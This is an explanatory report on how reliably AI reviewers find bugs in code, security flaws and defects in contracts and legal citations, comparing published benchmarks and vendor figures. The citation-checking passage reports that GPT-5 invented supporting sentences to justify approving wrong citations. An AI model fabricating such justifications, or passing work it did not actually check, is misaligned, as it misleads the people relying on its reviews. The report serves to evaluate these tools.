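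Kernel developers' experience varies. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), in another message in that thread, wrote that the false-positive rate had to come down "a fair bit" before he would want the reviews by email. He expected rapid improvement, though, and already planned to fix bugs that Sashiko had found in his own patches. A developer commenting on LWN (2026), a Linux news site, reported that most colleagues he had spoken to found the rate acceptable, and that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his recent sets of patches. He recommended it to developers submitting complex changes but thought that maintainers should not have to read its reports yet. In May, Kozlowski (2026) complained in *Stop false review statements* of so many false positives and misleading comments that he refused to consider the output a review.

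People may disagree partly because they count different things. bexelbie (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, sorted the findings by whether they concerned the patch itself, its interaction with other code, or older bugs nearby. A maintainer may welcome a correct comment about an older bug, but it may distract someone trying to get a small patch accepted. Andrew Morton, a senior kernel maintainer, has put Sashiko's hit rate at roughly 60%, but bexelbie notes that this is a rate per review, not per comment. It therefore can't be compared directly with the developers' 20%.

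### Following defects through several rounds

A buyer who sends work back for correction also needs to know whether the producer fixed it. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can tell, using MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 review tasks in five programming languages. Each task covers at least two rounds of comments and revisions, with an average of 3.8. The model has to list the defects and label each one as new, still open, resolved or reopened.

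Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest recall of the seven models, at 63%, with 58% precision. GPT-5.2 had 56% recall and 62% precision, and Qwen3 Max had the lowest recall, at 34%. The models could read the earlier discussion between the human reviewers and the developer, which already described many of the defects. The scores are much higher than those in SWR-Bench, but they do not measure how well a model finds defects on its own.

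Even with that help, the models often got a defect's status wrong. GPT-5.2 gave the correct status for 71% of the defects it found, so it found and correctly labeled only about 40% of all the defects. Across the models, the most common labeling error was to report a resolved defect as new, which wastes the producer's time. About 16% of the labeling errors marked an open defect as resolved. A buyer who releases payment once the list is clear would then pay for work that is still defective.

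Zheng and colleagues also sorted the missed defects by cause. In 25% of the misses, the model lost track of an unresolved defect from an earlier round. In 15%, it treated a partial fix as complete, and in 6.5% it accepted the developer's account without checking the code. Existing review tools did not help. GPT-5.2's recall fell from 56% to 34% when it ran inside PR-Agent, a tool built for a single round of review.

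### Which kinds of bug AI review finds

SWR-Bench and MCR-Bench use similar categories, so their results can be compared. The table shows the average recall of the models tested, with PR-Review on SWR-Bench and direct prompts on MCR-Bench.

| Kind of problem | Zeng and colleagues, SWR-Bench | Zheng and colleagues, MCR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, such as a wrong condition or calculation | 55% | 50% |
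| Handling of variables and resources | 53% | 50% |
| Missing checks for errors or unusual input | 40% | 56% |
| Interfaces between parts of the program | 41% | 45% |
| Use of outside systems and libraries | 36% | 41% |
| Major faults or missing features that sank the pull request | 19% | no such category |
| A better way to write working code | 19% | 42% |
| Wording of names and comments | 13% | 43% |

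AI reviewers are best at catching errors in local logic, where the mistake and the evidence for it are often close together. Errors caused by interface changes are harder to catch because the code they break may be in another file. For example, if a billing function starts returning cents instead of dollars, the function can look correct while every invoice that uses it is wrong.

Missing features are even harder to find, because there is no faulty line and the reviewer has to work out what the change should have contained. In SWR-Bench, the models found only 19% of the major problems that led a project to reject a pull request, a category that includes missing features. The models' low scores on wording and style are less worrying, since reviewers often disagree about these. Those scores are much higher in MCR-Bench, probably because the models could read what the human reviewers wanted.

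Concurrency bugs occur when two operations run at the same time and interfere with each other, as when two copies of the billing program charge for the same invoice. Neither SWR-Bench nor MCR-Bench has a separate category for them. CR-Bench does, but 80% of its bugs are structural, which leaves only about 35 across all the other categories. Sashiko has a stage for locking and synchronization, but its published figure of 53.6% covers every kind of bug. A buyer whose software handles many simultaneous payments therefore cannot assume that an overall recall figure applies to concurrency bugs.

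The evidence on performance bugs conflicts. Kumar and colleagues found that four of their five models caught none, including planted cases in which a program queries a database once per record instead of once for the whole list. Pereira and colleagues report that their agents did particularly well on bugs that make software inefficient. Kumar and colleagues had only 16 performance samples, so neither result deserves much weight. On memory bugs, all of the agents in CR-Bench scored zero. Pereira and colleagues say this is because such bugs usually show up only when the program runs.

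Serious defects seem somewhat easier to find than minor ones. In MCR-Bench, average recall was 52% for both critical and major defects but about 40% for minor and trivial ones. But recall was only 42% for defects severe enough to block further work.

### Comments that developers act on

Companies that run AI reviewers often report how developers respond to the comments. Lin and colleagues report a 36% acceptance rate for CodeRabbit. OpenAI gives a higher figure for its own reviewer, with Trębacz and colleagues reporting that the company's engineers changed their code after a little over half of the comments. When Anthropic launched its own reviewer, Code Review, in March 2026, it reported that its engineers had marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, and that the share of its pull requests receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%.

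The two companies measure different things. An engineer who ignores a bad comment has not marked it as incorrect, so Anthropic's figure could be very low even if many comments were useless. OpenAI's measure requires a change to the code, but that change might be a clearer variable name rather than a bug fix.

In CR-Bench, a judging model rated 84% of GPT-5.2's comments from a single pass as useful, but GPT-5.2 missed 73% of the known bugs. With a second look, it found ten more bugs, but the share of useful comments fell to 66%. A company that chose its reviewer by the share of useful comments would therefore pick the single-pass version, which misses more bugs.

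Developers can also accept comments that are wrong. In *False positive identification rate* (2026), a discussion among LWN readers, the commenter iabervon pointed out that a persuasive false alarm could lead a developer to break working code. If that happened often enough, a reviewer could catch half of the bugs and still make the software worse. Another reader, Paf, thought the worry was overblown because they had not yet seen Sashiko wrongly insist on a fix. The 53.6% figure does not show which of them is right, because Sashiko's developers measured whether it found old bugs, not what people did with its comments.

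The delivery company DoorDash deals with the problem by comparing developers' feedback, the software's behavior in production and an LLM judge's verdict. When these conflict over a finding, its staff inspect the evidence and decide whether the defect is real.

### Why the published rates differ so much

The table below gives the highest recall in each study, with the precision of the same reviewer.

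| Study | Known problems | Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | All changes that humans requested | GPT-5 in PR-Review | 36% | 15% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Requested changes that affect behavior | GPT-5 in PR-Review | 65% | 15% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Human comments turned into tests | Claude Code | 32% | not measured |
| Pereira and colleagues | Bugs that humans missed | GPT-5.2, with a second look | 33% | 5% |
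| Linux Foundation | Kernel bugs that humans missed | Sashiko with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | over 80% (rough estimate) |
| Kumar and colleagues | 100 planted bugs and 50 real pull requests | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 49% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Defects over several rounds, with discussion visible | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 58% |

Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the variation to planted bugs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.85 on their planted bugs but only 0.07 on their real pull requests, and they conclude that planted bugs greatly exaggerate what AI reviewers can do. Their real samples are too flawed to support so large a difference. The pull requests were bug fixes, and a program marked every block of code that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. If the models reviewed the fixes as submitted, a model that correctly reported no bugs in a good fix would have scored zero.

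The same model did far better on Martian's 50 pull requests, where people had written the answer key, finding 41% of the problems for an F1 of 0.36. Planted bugs may still be easier to find, since the planted changes had a median length of 5 lines and the real ones 117. But length and origin are hard to separate in this study, because every change under 10 lines was planted and every one over 50 was real. One author works for VibeOps, whose review system supplied the instructions for the models.

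The share of defects found also depends on how many a change contains. In SWR-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38% of the requested changes in pull requests that had only one, but 9% in those with five or more. It made an average of 1.3 findings per pull request, too few to cover five problems. A short list of findings may therefore look reassuring even when a delivery has many defects, and most of them could remain after the producer fixes everything listed.

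The same model can also find different bugs each time it reviews the same code. When Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times, only 27 of the requested changes appeared in all five reviews. Merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its recall from 14% to 30%. Sashiko's developers warn that it may find a bug on one run and miss it on the next.

The software around the model can matter as much as the model itself. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* reports a twofold improvement over standard language models on C++ changes linked to past faults, achieved by selecting the relevant code, giving several models different roles and filtering out false alarms. Tests also vary widely in what they count as catching a bug. In Bug Hunt Bench, a test run by Product Compass, a model gets credit only for fixing the bug in the code, not for describing it correctly.

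All the models in the table have newer successors, such as the pair that caught 66% of the critical bugs in GitHub's ReviewBench. A buyer without test results of its own might reasonably plan on a single AI review finding about half of the bugs that affect behavior. That estimate should be lower if the reviewer sees only the diff or the change is likely to contain many defects.

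## Why one clean review is weak evidence: repeated searches for security flaws

If an AI reviewer finds about half of the serious bugs in a delivery, a buyer who gets a clean report may want to run the same review again. Zeng and colleagues saw that repeated runs find different bugs, but a second run adds less if it tends to miss the same bugs as the first. Most of the evidence on this comes from searches for security flaws. Publicly disclosed flaws have an official identifier, called a CVE, and usually a documented fix, so researchers can check whether a scan found a particular one.

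### Why the results change

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, choosing each partly at random but favoring more likely ones. Small differences add up over a long review. One run may trace a possible flaw in the refund code through four files, while another moves on to other code after reading a reassuring comment in the first file.

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) traced where the differences arise. Their system turns past security fixes into rules, uses ordinary software to list every place in a program where a rule might apply, and has a language model judge each place. They ran it ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, and GPT-5 mini judged the same 8,115 places each time.

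The ten runs each reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws, but the locations varied. Of the 243 different locations reported across all runs, only 56 appeared in every run, and 55 appeared in just one. When a run left out a location that another run had reported, the model had examined the code and judged it safe in 98% of cases. In the rest, it gave no firm verdict. No omissions came from a crash.

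The model judged small groups of places from the same file together, and when its verdict on one changed between runs, its verdicts on the others tended to change too. One change in its reasoning can therefore cause a run to miss several flaws. Locations flagged by two or more judgments within a run appeared in all ten runs 73% of the time, compared with 16% for locations flagged by only one.

### Fifty flaws that models sometimes miss

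Simecek, Cadek and Buran (2026), in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, studied this variation on a larger scale for AISLE, which sells AI security scanning. They ran each of 50 models ten times on each of 50 publicly known flaws, for 25,000 trials. A single pass by the strongest model would find 26.7 of the 50 flaws on average.

They then set a reliability target, which was at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more of the flaws. Reaching it by repeating the strongest model cost $41, while a mix of cheap models reached it for under $1. (A later section covers why mixing models helps.)

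The researchers deliberately chose flaws that models find on some runs and miss on others, leaving out those that models always or never find. The result of 26.7 out of 50 is therefore not a detection rate for security flaws in general. The selection also makes repeated passes look more effective than they would be on a full set of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which a model always finds 30, never finds 20 and finds the other 50 about as often as the strongest model did in this test. One pass will find about 57 of the 100, and no number of passes will find more than 80. In a test of only the middle 50, repeated passes would appear to find nearly all of them. The $41 and $1 costs also apply only to flaws that at least some runs can find.

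### The chance of missing a flaw every time

Let p be the chance that one run finds a particular flaw. If the runs are independent, the chance that all k of them miss it is:

(1 − p)^k

If each run has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, three independent runs will all miss it 12.5% of the time. However, *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* found that repeated results varied more than this calculation allows. Some models found a given flaw more reliably than their overall strength and the flaw's overall difficulty would predict, and others less reliably.

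The beta-binomial model allows for this by treating the AI model's real chance of finding the flaw as an unknown number q, scattered around the predicted value p. The concentration κ sets how widely q is scattered. If κ is very large, q is always close to p and the simple formula holds. If κ is small, q may be far from p, and a run that misses the flaw is a sign that the next run will probably miss it too.

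Before any runs, the chance of a miss is 1 − p, which can also be written as b/κ, where b = κ(1 − p). Each miss makes a low q more likely and adds one to both the top and the bottom of that fraction. Multiplying the successive chances gives the probability that all k runs miss:

b/κ × (b + 1)/(κ + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(κ + k − 1)

The study estimated κ at about 6.8. With p = 0.5, b is 3.4, and the chance that three runs all miss is 3.4/6.8 × 4.4/7.8 × 5.4/8.8, or about 17%. The chance of a miss is 50% on the first run, 56% on the second if the first missed, and 61% on the third if the first two missed. The table compares the two formulas for this flaw and for one that is much harder to find.

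| Runs that all miss | p = 0.5, independent | p = 0.5, beta-binomial | p = 0.1, independent | p = 0.1, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 28% | 81% | 82% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% | 73% | 76% |
| 5 | 3% | 8% | 59% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 35% | 51% |

To get the chance of missing the easier flaw below 5%, a buyer needs five runs under the first formula and seven under the second. For the harder flaw, the first formula gives 29 runs and the second roughly 480. The 480 is not a precise estimate, because it depends on the exact shape of the beta distribution at very low values of q. But it shows that assuming independence can greatly understate the number of runs needed to find hard flaws.

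Both formulas use the value of p for a particular flaw, but a buyer usually knows only the average across many flaws. Suppose a reviewer finds half of the flaws 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so its average recall is 50%. Even if its runs are independent, three runs will miss a flaw 36% of the time on average, almost three times the 12.5% that the simple formula gives for a p of 50%.

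A clean report should therefore change the buyer's estimate only modestly. If the billing software has a 30% chance of containing a certain serious flaw and p = 0.5, one clean run lowers that chance to about 18%, and three lower it to about 7% under the beta-binomial model. If p = 0.1, the chance is still about 25% after three clean runs.

### How much repeating adds

The security company Snyk ran five set-ups of Anthropic's Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) report in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* that the models found known flaws fairly consistently. Counting each set-up separately, they found 158 known flaws at least once, and 134 of these in all five runs. The models also made 161 reports that were not in the answer key, and 80 of these appeared in only one run.

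The test can't establish that real flaws recur across runs while false alarms come and go. Its answer key is the output of Snyk's own conventional scanner and is probably incomplete. In one application, all 25 runs reported a likely real database flaw that was missing from the key. In another, all 25 falsely reported a similar flaw in a function that never touches a database. The scoring also exaggerates how much more consistently models report known flaws than extra ones. A model got credit for a known flaw if it named the right type anywhere in the application, while an extra report that moved to a different line counted as a new one.

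Two other studies used larger programs. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), also from AISLE, tested ten inexpensive models on 95 known flaws in eight open-source projects, with four passes per model. The last three passes added about 12 to 20 flaws to each model's total, and the best model found 65 overall. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed the same flaw on at least one other pass. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and supporting software twice each on a production system whose flaws were not public at the time.

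The table shows what share of the combined findings from all runs an average run contained. The lowest possible share falls as the number of runs rises, from half with two runs to a tenth with ten.

| Study | Findings counted | Runs | Share in an average run | Lowest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tal and colleagues | Flaws in the answer key | 5 | 88% to 97% | 20% |
| Tal and colleagues | Extra reports | 5 | 44% | 20% |
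| Wu and colleagues | Suspected flaws, mostly unconfirmed | 10 | 55% | 10% |
| Simecek and colleagues | Known flaws | 4 | 68% | 25% |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde | Security findings | 2 | 68% to 91% | 50% |

For most of these reviewers, a second run is worth doing, though each further run adds less. In the Pillow scans, the second run added an average of 32 locations and the third added 18. Five runs found 86% of the locations that ten runs found.

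### Flaws that repetition does not reach

The combined list omits every flaw that all the runs missed. The old version of Pillow contained 21 flaws that its developers later disclosed and fixed, but the 8,115 places that the model judged included only five of them. The first stage never listed 14 of the others, in eight cases because no rule covered that type of flaw, and a filter removed the remaining two. Across ten runs, the model reported four of the five it judged, so Wu and colleagues' system found four of the 21 flaws and could not have found more than five.

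A model can also read the right code every time and still miss the flaw. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave six models the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw. They used five prompts and ran every combination of model, plugin and prompt three times. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with detection rates of 55%, 70% and 65% in the three rounds. But no model found the flaw in one plugin, Responsive Lightbox, in any of 90 attempts, even though two of the five prompts named the type of flaw to look for.

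Consistent results therefore do little to show that code is free of flaws. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result in all three rounds for 95% of plugin-prompt combinations, more than any other model, yet it found the known flaw only 48% of the time. In the Snyk test, one version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same results every time on the largest application but missed every known flaw that would let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

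HoF-Bench suggests that missed flaws are more likely in some programming languages than in others. In four passes, the median model found 81% of the known flaws in JavaScript, the best result for any language, but 31% of those in C. C also accounted for nine of the 11 flaws that no model found when given a background briefing on the code. Simecek and colleagues speculate that the evidence for a flaw in C is often spread over many parts of a program. These figures are probably generous, because the models were told which files to examine and AISLE's own AI had originally found every flaw in the test.

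### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI has nevertheless found serious flaws in code that experts had studied for years. By July 2026, AISLE credited its system with 287 CVEs in 78 projects, including the widely used security library OpenSSL. In the most prominent case, the programming language PHP received emergency fixes in October for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one flaw meant that if a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid.

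The danger was partly known already. Calif's *php2shell*, an account by one of the security firms that found the flaws, traces it back to a memory-limit flaw that Stefan Esser published in 2004. In 2024, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the new problem while fixing an issue from an outside audit. Nobody found a concrete way to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. The foundation also had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it does not say in its account whether that scan flagged the problem.

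Calif began a new audit on July 30, 2026, and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz followed on August 24. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz used the same model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. Three teams reported the same flaw within two weeks, so a lucky find is unlikely. AI-assisted experts had demonstrated an attack that the people who were vaguely worried about the problem in 2024 had not managed to produce.

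The case does not provide a detection rate, because nobody has published how many runs missed the flaws. Calif wrote that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model, and that no model could yet find every bug with simple prompts. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs but also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

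OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. The AI-assisted teams reported the problem in August, but according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out.

### Finding some flaws and ruling out the rest

A reviewer can be good at finding serious flaws but bad at certifying that none remain. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, each with a 50% chance of being found in a single run, and finding one does not affect the chance of finding another. One run will find at least one flaw 99.9% of the time, but all ten only 0.1% of the time. Under the beta-binomial model, the chance of having found all ten is about 15% after three runs and about 83% after ten. If even one of the flaws is like the one in Responsive Lightbox, the chance of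 finding all ten stays close to zero however often the buyer repeats the review.

A buyer relying on a clean result should therefore ask how many runs it is based on, which files the model examined and which types of flaw the system can detect. More runs are worth buying when the reviewer covered the right code but its findings still change from run to run. If the system skipped part of the code or has no rule for a type of flaw, the money is better spent on a different kind of check. The PHP Foundation has continued to look for flaws since the August reports, and another security firm, Trail of Bits, is now also auditing the code.

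## How well AI review finds problems in contracts and legal documents

Legal review can mean finding a clause of a certain type, noticing that an expected clause is missing, judging whether a clause is unfavorable or unlawful, or checking that a cited authority supports what the document says. Models are much better at some of these tasks than at others, so a high score on one is weak evidence of how well a model does the others.

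Suppose the buyer's supply contract includes this sentence:

> The Supplier's total liability under this agreement shall not exceed the fees paid under this agreement.

An AI reviewer asked to find a cap on liability can quote the right clause and still miss that it is bad for the buyer. Suppose a contract caps the supplier's liability at the fees paid so far, with no exceptions. On its face, the cap applies even if the supplier commits fraud or leaks confidential data, and if something goes wrong in the first month, the fees paid may be close to zero. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) describe almost the same wording in a clause drafted by GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, and object that it lacks exceptions for fraud, confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property.

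### Finding a clause

*ContractEval*, from August 2025, tests 19 models on 102 commercial contracts and 41 types of clause that lawyers often look for. Specially trained law students had marked the relevant text under lawyers' supervision. A model got credit only if its quotation covered all of the marked text. In about 70% of the 4,128 combinations of contract and question, the contract had no clause of the type in question, so the right answer was "no related clause."

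The published results give F1 and F2, a version of F1 that puts more weight on recall. Together, these scores are enough to calculate recall and precision, assuming they pool all the questions. They also show roughly how often each model quoted text when the contract had no relevant clause.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Said "no related clause" when there was one | Quoted a clause when there was none |
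|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 60% | 7% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 38% | 1% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 45% | 3% | 32% |
| Qwen3 8B (compressed) | 35% | 73% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31% | 13% | 0% | 85% |

The four proprietary models wrongly reported that no clause existed in 1% to 7% of cases. The open models, which a law firm can run on its own computers, did so in 0% to 31% of cases. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, had the 0% rate because it quoted something almost every time, though the text it quoted was usually wrong.

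GPT-4.1 missed 31% of the clauses. It wrongly marked only 7% as absent, and for the other 24% it quoted text that left out at least part of the answer. The second kind of error is often less serious, because the quotation may still lead a lawyer to the right part of the contract.

Performance varies widely between types of clause, which the averages hide. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of around 0.9 for the governing law and the names of the parties, but close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a contract from renewing. Missing one of those last three is more likely to lose a buyer money than missing the parties' names. These are mid-2025 models, and newer ones are probably better, but an overall score can still hide failure on the few clauses that matter most.

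### Noticing that a clause is missing

Missing clauses can be expensive. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, a construction dispute in which the contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee under the contract.

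The last column of the table above matters most to a buyer with a list of required clauses. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never overlooked a clause completely, but when a clause was absent, it quoted some other text about half the time. If it filled in the buyer's checklist, it would mark many missing clauses as present, and someone would have to read the quotations to catch the errors.

Language models seem able to work out what belongs in a contract. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked models to predict it from the rest of the document. The models succeeded nearly nine times in ten. However, they were told that a term was missing, whereas a reviewer has to notice the gap.

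The best evidence on how to help AI reviewers find omissions comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports on AI systems that checked clinical notes for missing information. Rewording the question and taking a vote of several answers did little, and extra reasoning helped but did not fix the problem. Listing every fact from the consultation and asking separately whether the note contained each one worked much better. Even this method failed when the information missing from one part of the note was repeated in another.

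A contract has no recorded consultation to compare it with, so the list of required terms has to come from the buyer's playbook or the agreed term sheet. The list replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with narrower ones, such as "Does the contract require the supplier to report a data breach within 48 hours?"

LegalOn, which sells contract-review software, built its product on a similar principle, with about 21 separate checks per contract. In *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), LegalOn tested its own product against 11 AI models and ranked it first. The benchmark doesn't measure detection rates. An AI judge read two reviews of the same contract without knowing their source and chose the better one, so the winner could still have missed a defect. The rival models also had to check every guideline in a single pass, so some of LegalOn's lead may come from splitting up the work, which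 a buyer can do with any model.

LegalOn's list of common errors is more useful than its ranking. According to the company, general models often accept a clause on the right topic without checking the number in it, or pass a contract that meets only one part of a two-part requirement. They may also mark a non-disclosure agreement as defining its purpose when it doesn't, because such agreements usually do.

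### Judging whether a clause is a problem

In November 2025, Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested how well AI review finds problems in contracts using CLAUSE, a set of more than 7,500 altered contracts. A language model inserted five kinds of flaw: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, broken structure and contradiction. Each kind had two versions, one that conflicted with another part of the contract and one that conflicted with the law, making ten categories.

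In the simplest task, four models gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The table shows the results for the altered commercial contracts, with the range across the ten categories.

| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% to 96% | 48% to 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% to 85% | 36% to 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% to 72%, but 7% for structural conflicts with the law | 7% to 44% |
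| GPT-4o mini | 47% to 62% | 27% to 39% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall, precision and accuracy together imply that it flagged about 95% of the unaltered originals. It flagged nearly all the altered contracts too, so its answers were almost useless for determining whether a contract had been altered.

Some of those false alarms may have been correct, since unaltered contracts have defects too. Spellbook, another vendor, found drafting errors in 60% of more than 3,000 contracts (Carolino, 2026, *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*). By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o mini flagged about 82% of the originals in one category but only 48% of the altered versions. No obvious weakness in a model would produce that pattern, so the test set-up may be faulty.

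The harder tasks, which reveal more about legal judgment, required the models to point to the flawed text and name the law it broke. Even the best of the four models, all of which are now old, named the right law less than 14% of the time. Their explanations scored about 4 out of 5 for clarity but usually below 3 for completeness, so buyers can't assume that a well-written explanation reflects sound analysis.

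*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026), a Japanese test from October 2026, includes a much newer AI system. The test used model contracts published by the Japanese government and the official commentary on them. The AI acted for a startup, read one clause at a time, and had to list the risks, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. The official commentary supplied three to six points per clause, and the score was the share of those points that the AI's answer covered.

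Claude Opus 5.5's reviews of 93 clauses covered 47.5% of the checklist points, while the open models' reviews of the same clauses covered 17% to 27%. Opus 5.5 also condensed the commentary into the checklists and graded its own reviews. Shin warns that it may have favored its own answers, so its true coverage could be lower.

Many of the clauses were sound, and a checklist point could be the reason for a clause rather than a defect in it, so this result does not mean that Opus 5.5 misses half of the defects in a contract. For example, one point about a trademark license was that misuse by the licensee could get the trademark cancelled. Opus 5.5 made that point, while Shin's smaller model missed it and produced a fluent but generic list of concerns.

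The checklists award points for knowing what matters to a particular client, such as how a clause might complicate the later sale of a startup. Ignorance of the law is probably not the main reason for the low score, since the same model earned 171 of 175 points on the multiple-choice section of the 2026 Japanese bar exam.

Shin also planted 26 kinds of one-sided term in sound contracts and trained a model on reviews that caught them, but the model's checklist score barely changed. A reviewer that does well on planted flaws may therefore still miss much of what an experienced lawyer would raise.

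### Comparisons with lawyers

Lawyers miss problems too, so a buyer needs to know how AI review compares with theirs. The first large independent comparison was the Vals Legal AI Report of February 2025. Law firms supplied more than 500 samples of real work, and Vals AI, an evaluation company, compared four AI products with a group of lawyers. According to the legal-technology site LawNext, the lawyers did not know they were taking part in a study.

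The task closest to contract review was redlining, or marking proposed changes in a contract. The lawyers scored 79.7%, and the best AI product, Harvey, scored 65%. Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025) reports margins of error of about five percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap. The lawyers also scored higher on research in US company filings, by 70.1% to 55.2%.

On simpler tasks, the AI did as well as the lawyers or better. Harvey scored 75.1% at extracting data from documents, compared with 71.1% for the lawyers. At answering questions about a document, it scored 94.8%, compared with their 70.1%. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that within the tasks, too, the AI did better than the lawyers on easy cases and worse on complex ones.

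The vendors had some control over which results the public saw. Each chose its own tasks, and LexisNexis withdrew from all but one after the report was written.

Later independent tests favor the AI more clearly, but they cover other kinds of legal work:

- In a September 2025 test of contract drafting, lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 73.3% of the time. The best individual lawyer reached 70%, according to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025).
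- Vals AI followed up in October 2025 with 200 questions on US law. Four AI products, including ChatGPT, beat the lawyers and finished within four points of each other, as described in LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).
- In a 2026 Stanford study of 40 contract-law questions, law professors strongly preferred AI answers to those of their colleagues and flagged them as misleading or harmful far less often, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*.

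A model that drafts well and knows the law should review better than the products of early 2025 did. Harvey's 65% is therefore a poor guide to current tools, although none of these later tests measured how many problems an AI finds in someone else's contract.

Older comparisons of contract review came from vendors and are mainly of historical interest. LawGeex, which sold contract-review software, compared its product with lawyers in 2018, before the current generation of language models. *Legal Tech AI Matches LPO Accuracy on Contract Review* (Blake, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Onit, another legal software company. In that study, a 2023 version of GPT-4 matched outsourced reviewers at deciding whether a contract had a given issue, with an F-score of 0.87, but was worse at showing where the issue was. It would have been a reasonable first filter if someone else found the exact wording.

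### Checking that a citation supports the text

Legal opinions and court briefs, unlike most contracts, rely heavily on cited cases. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. A database search can catch an invented case, but it is harder to notice when a real case does not support the sentence that cites it.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model set-ups on this problem, using about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma left some citations unchanged. In others, Verma substituted an unrelated case, substituted a case cited elsewhere in the same document, or changed only the page number. The models received the text of the cited page, so they did not have to find it.

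They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the substitutes that came from the same document. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

The models often accepted a page because it was about the right subject. In one example, an opinion quoted a statement that courts must analyze a company's words in context, and the altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation, wrote that the page explicitly made the point, and supplied a sentence that was not there. It invented a justification like this in about two-thirds of its misses.

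A text search would have caught many of these errors without any legal judgment. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a citation with a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. The table shows the effect on court opinions.

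| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Sound citations flagged, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 52% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 13% | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 35% | 78% | 49% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but would be tiresome to use, because it flagged half of the correct citations under the strict prompt. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose 15 points while its false alarm rate rose only one point, but it still missed almost half of the wrong pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for briefs suggest that, in a brief with 50 citations, two of them to the wrong page, it would catch one or two of the errors and falsely flag about six correct citations.

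The real detection rates may be slightly higher. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some altered citations may still have supported the text by chance.

### Why lawyers dispute the answer key

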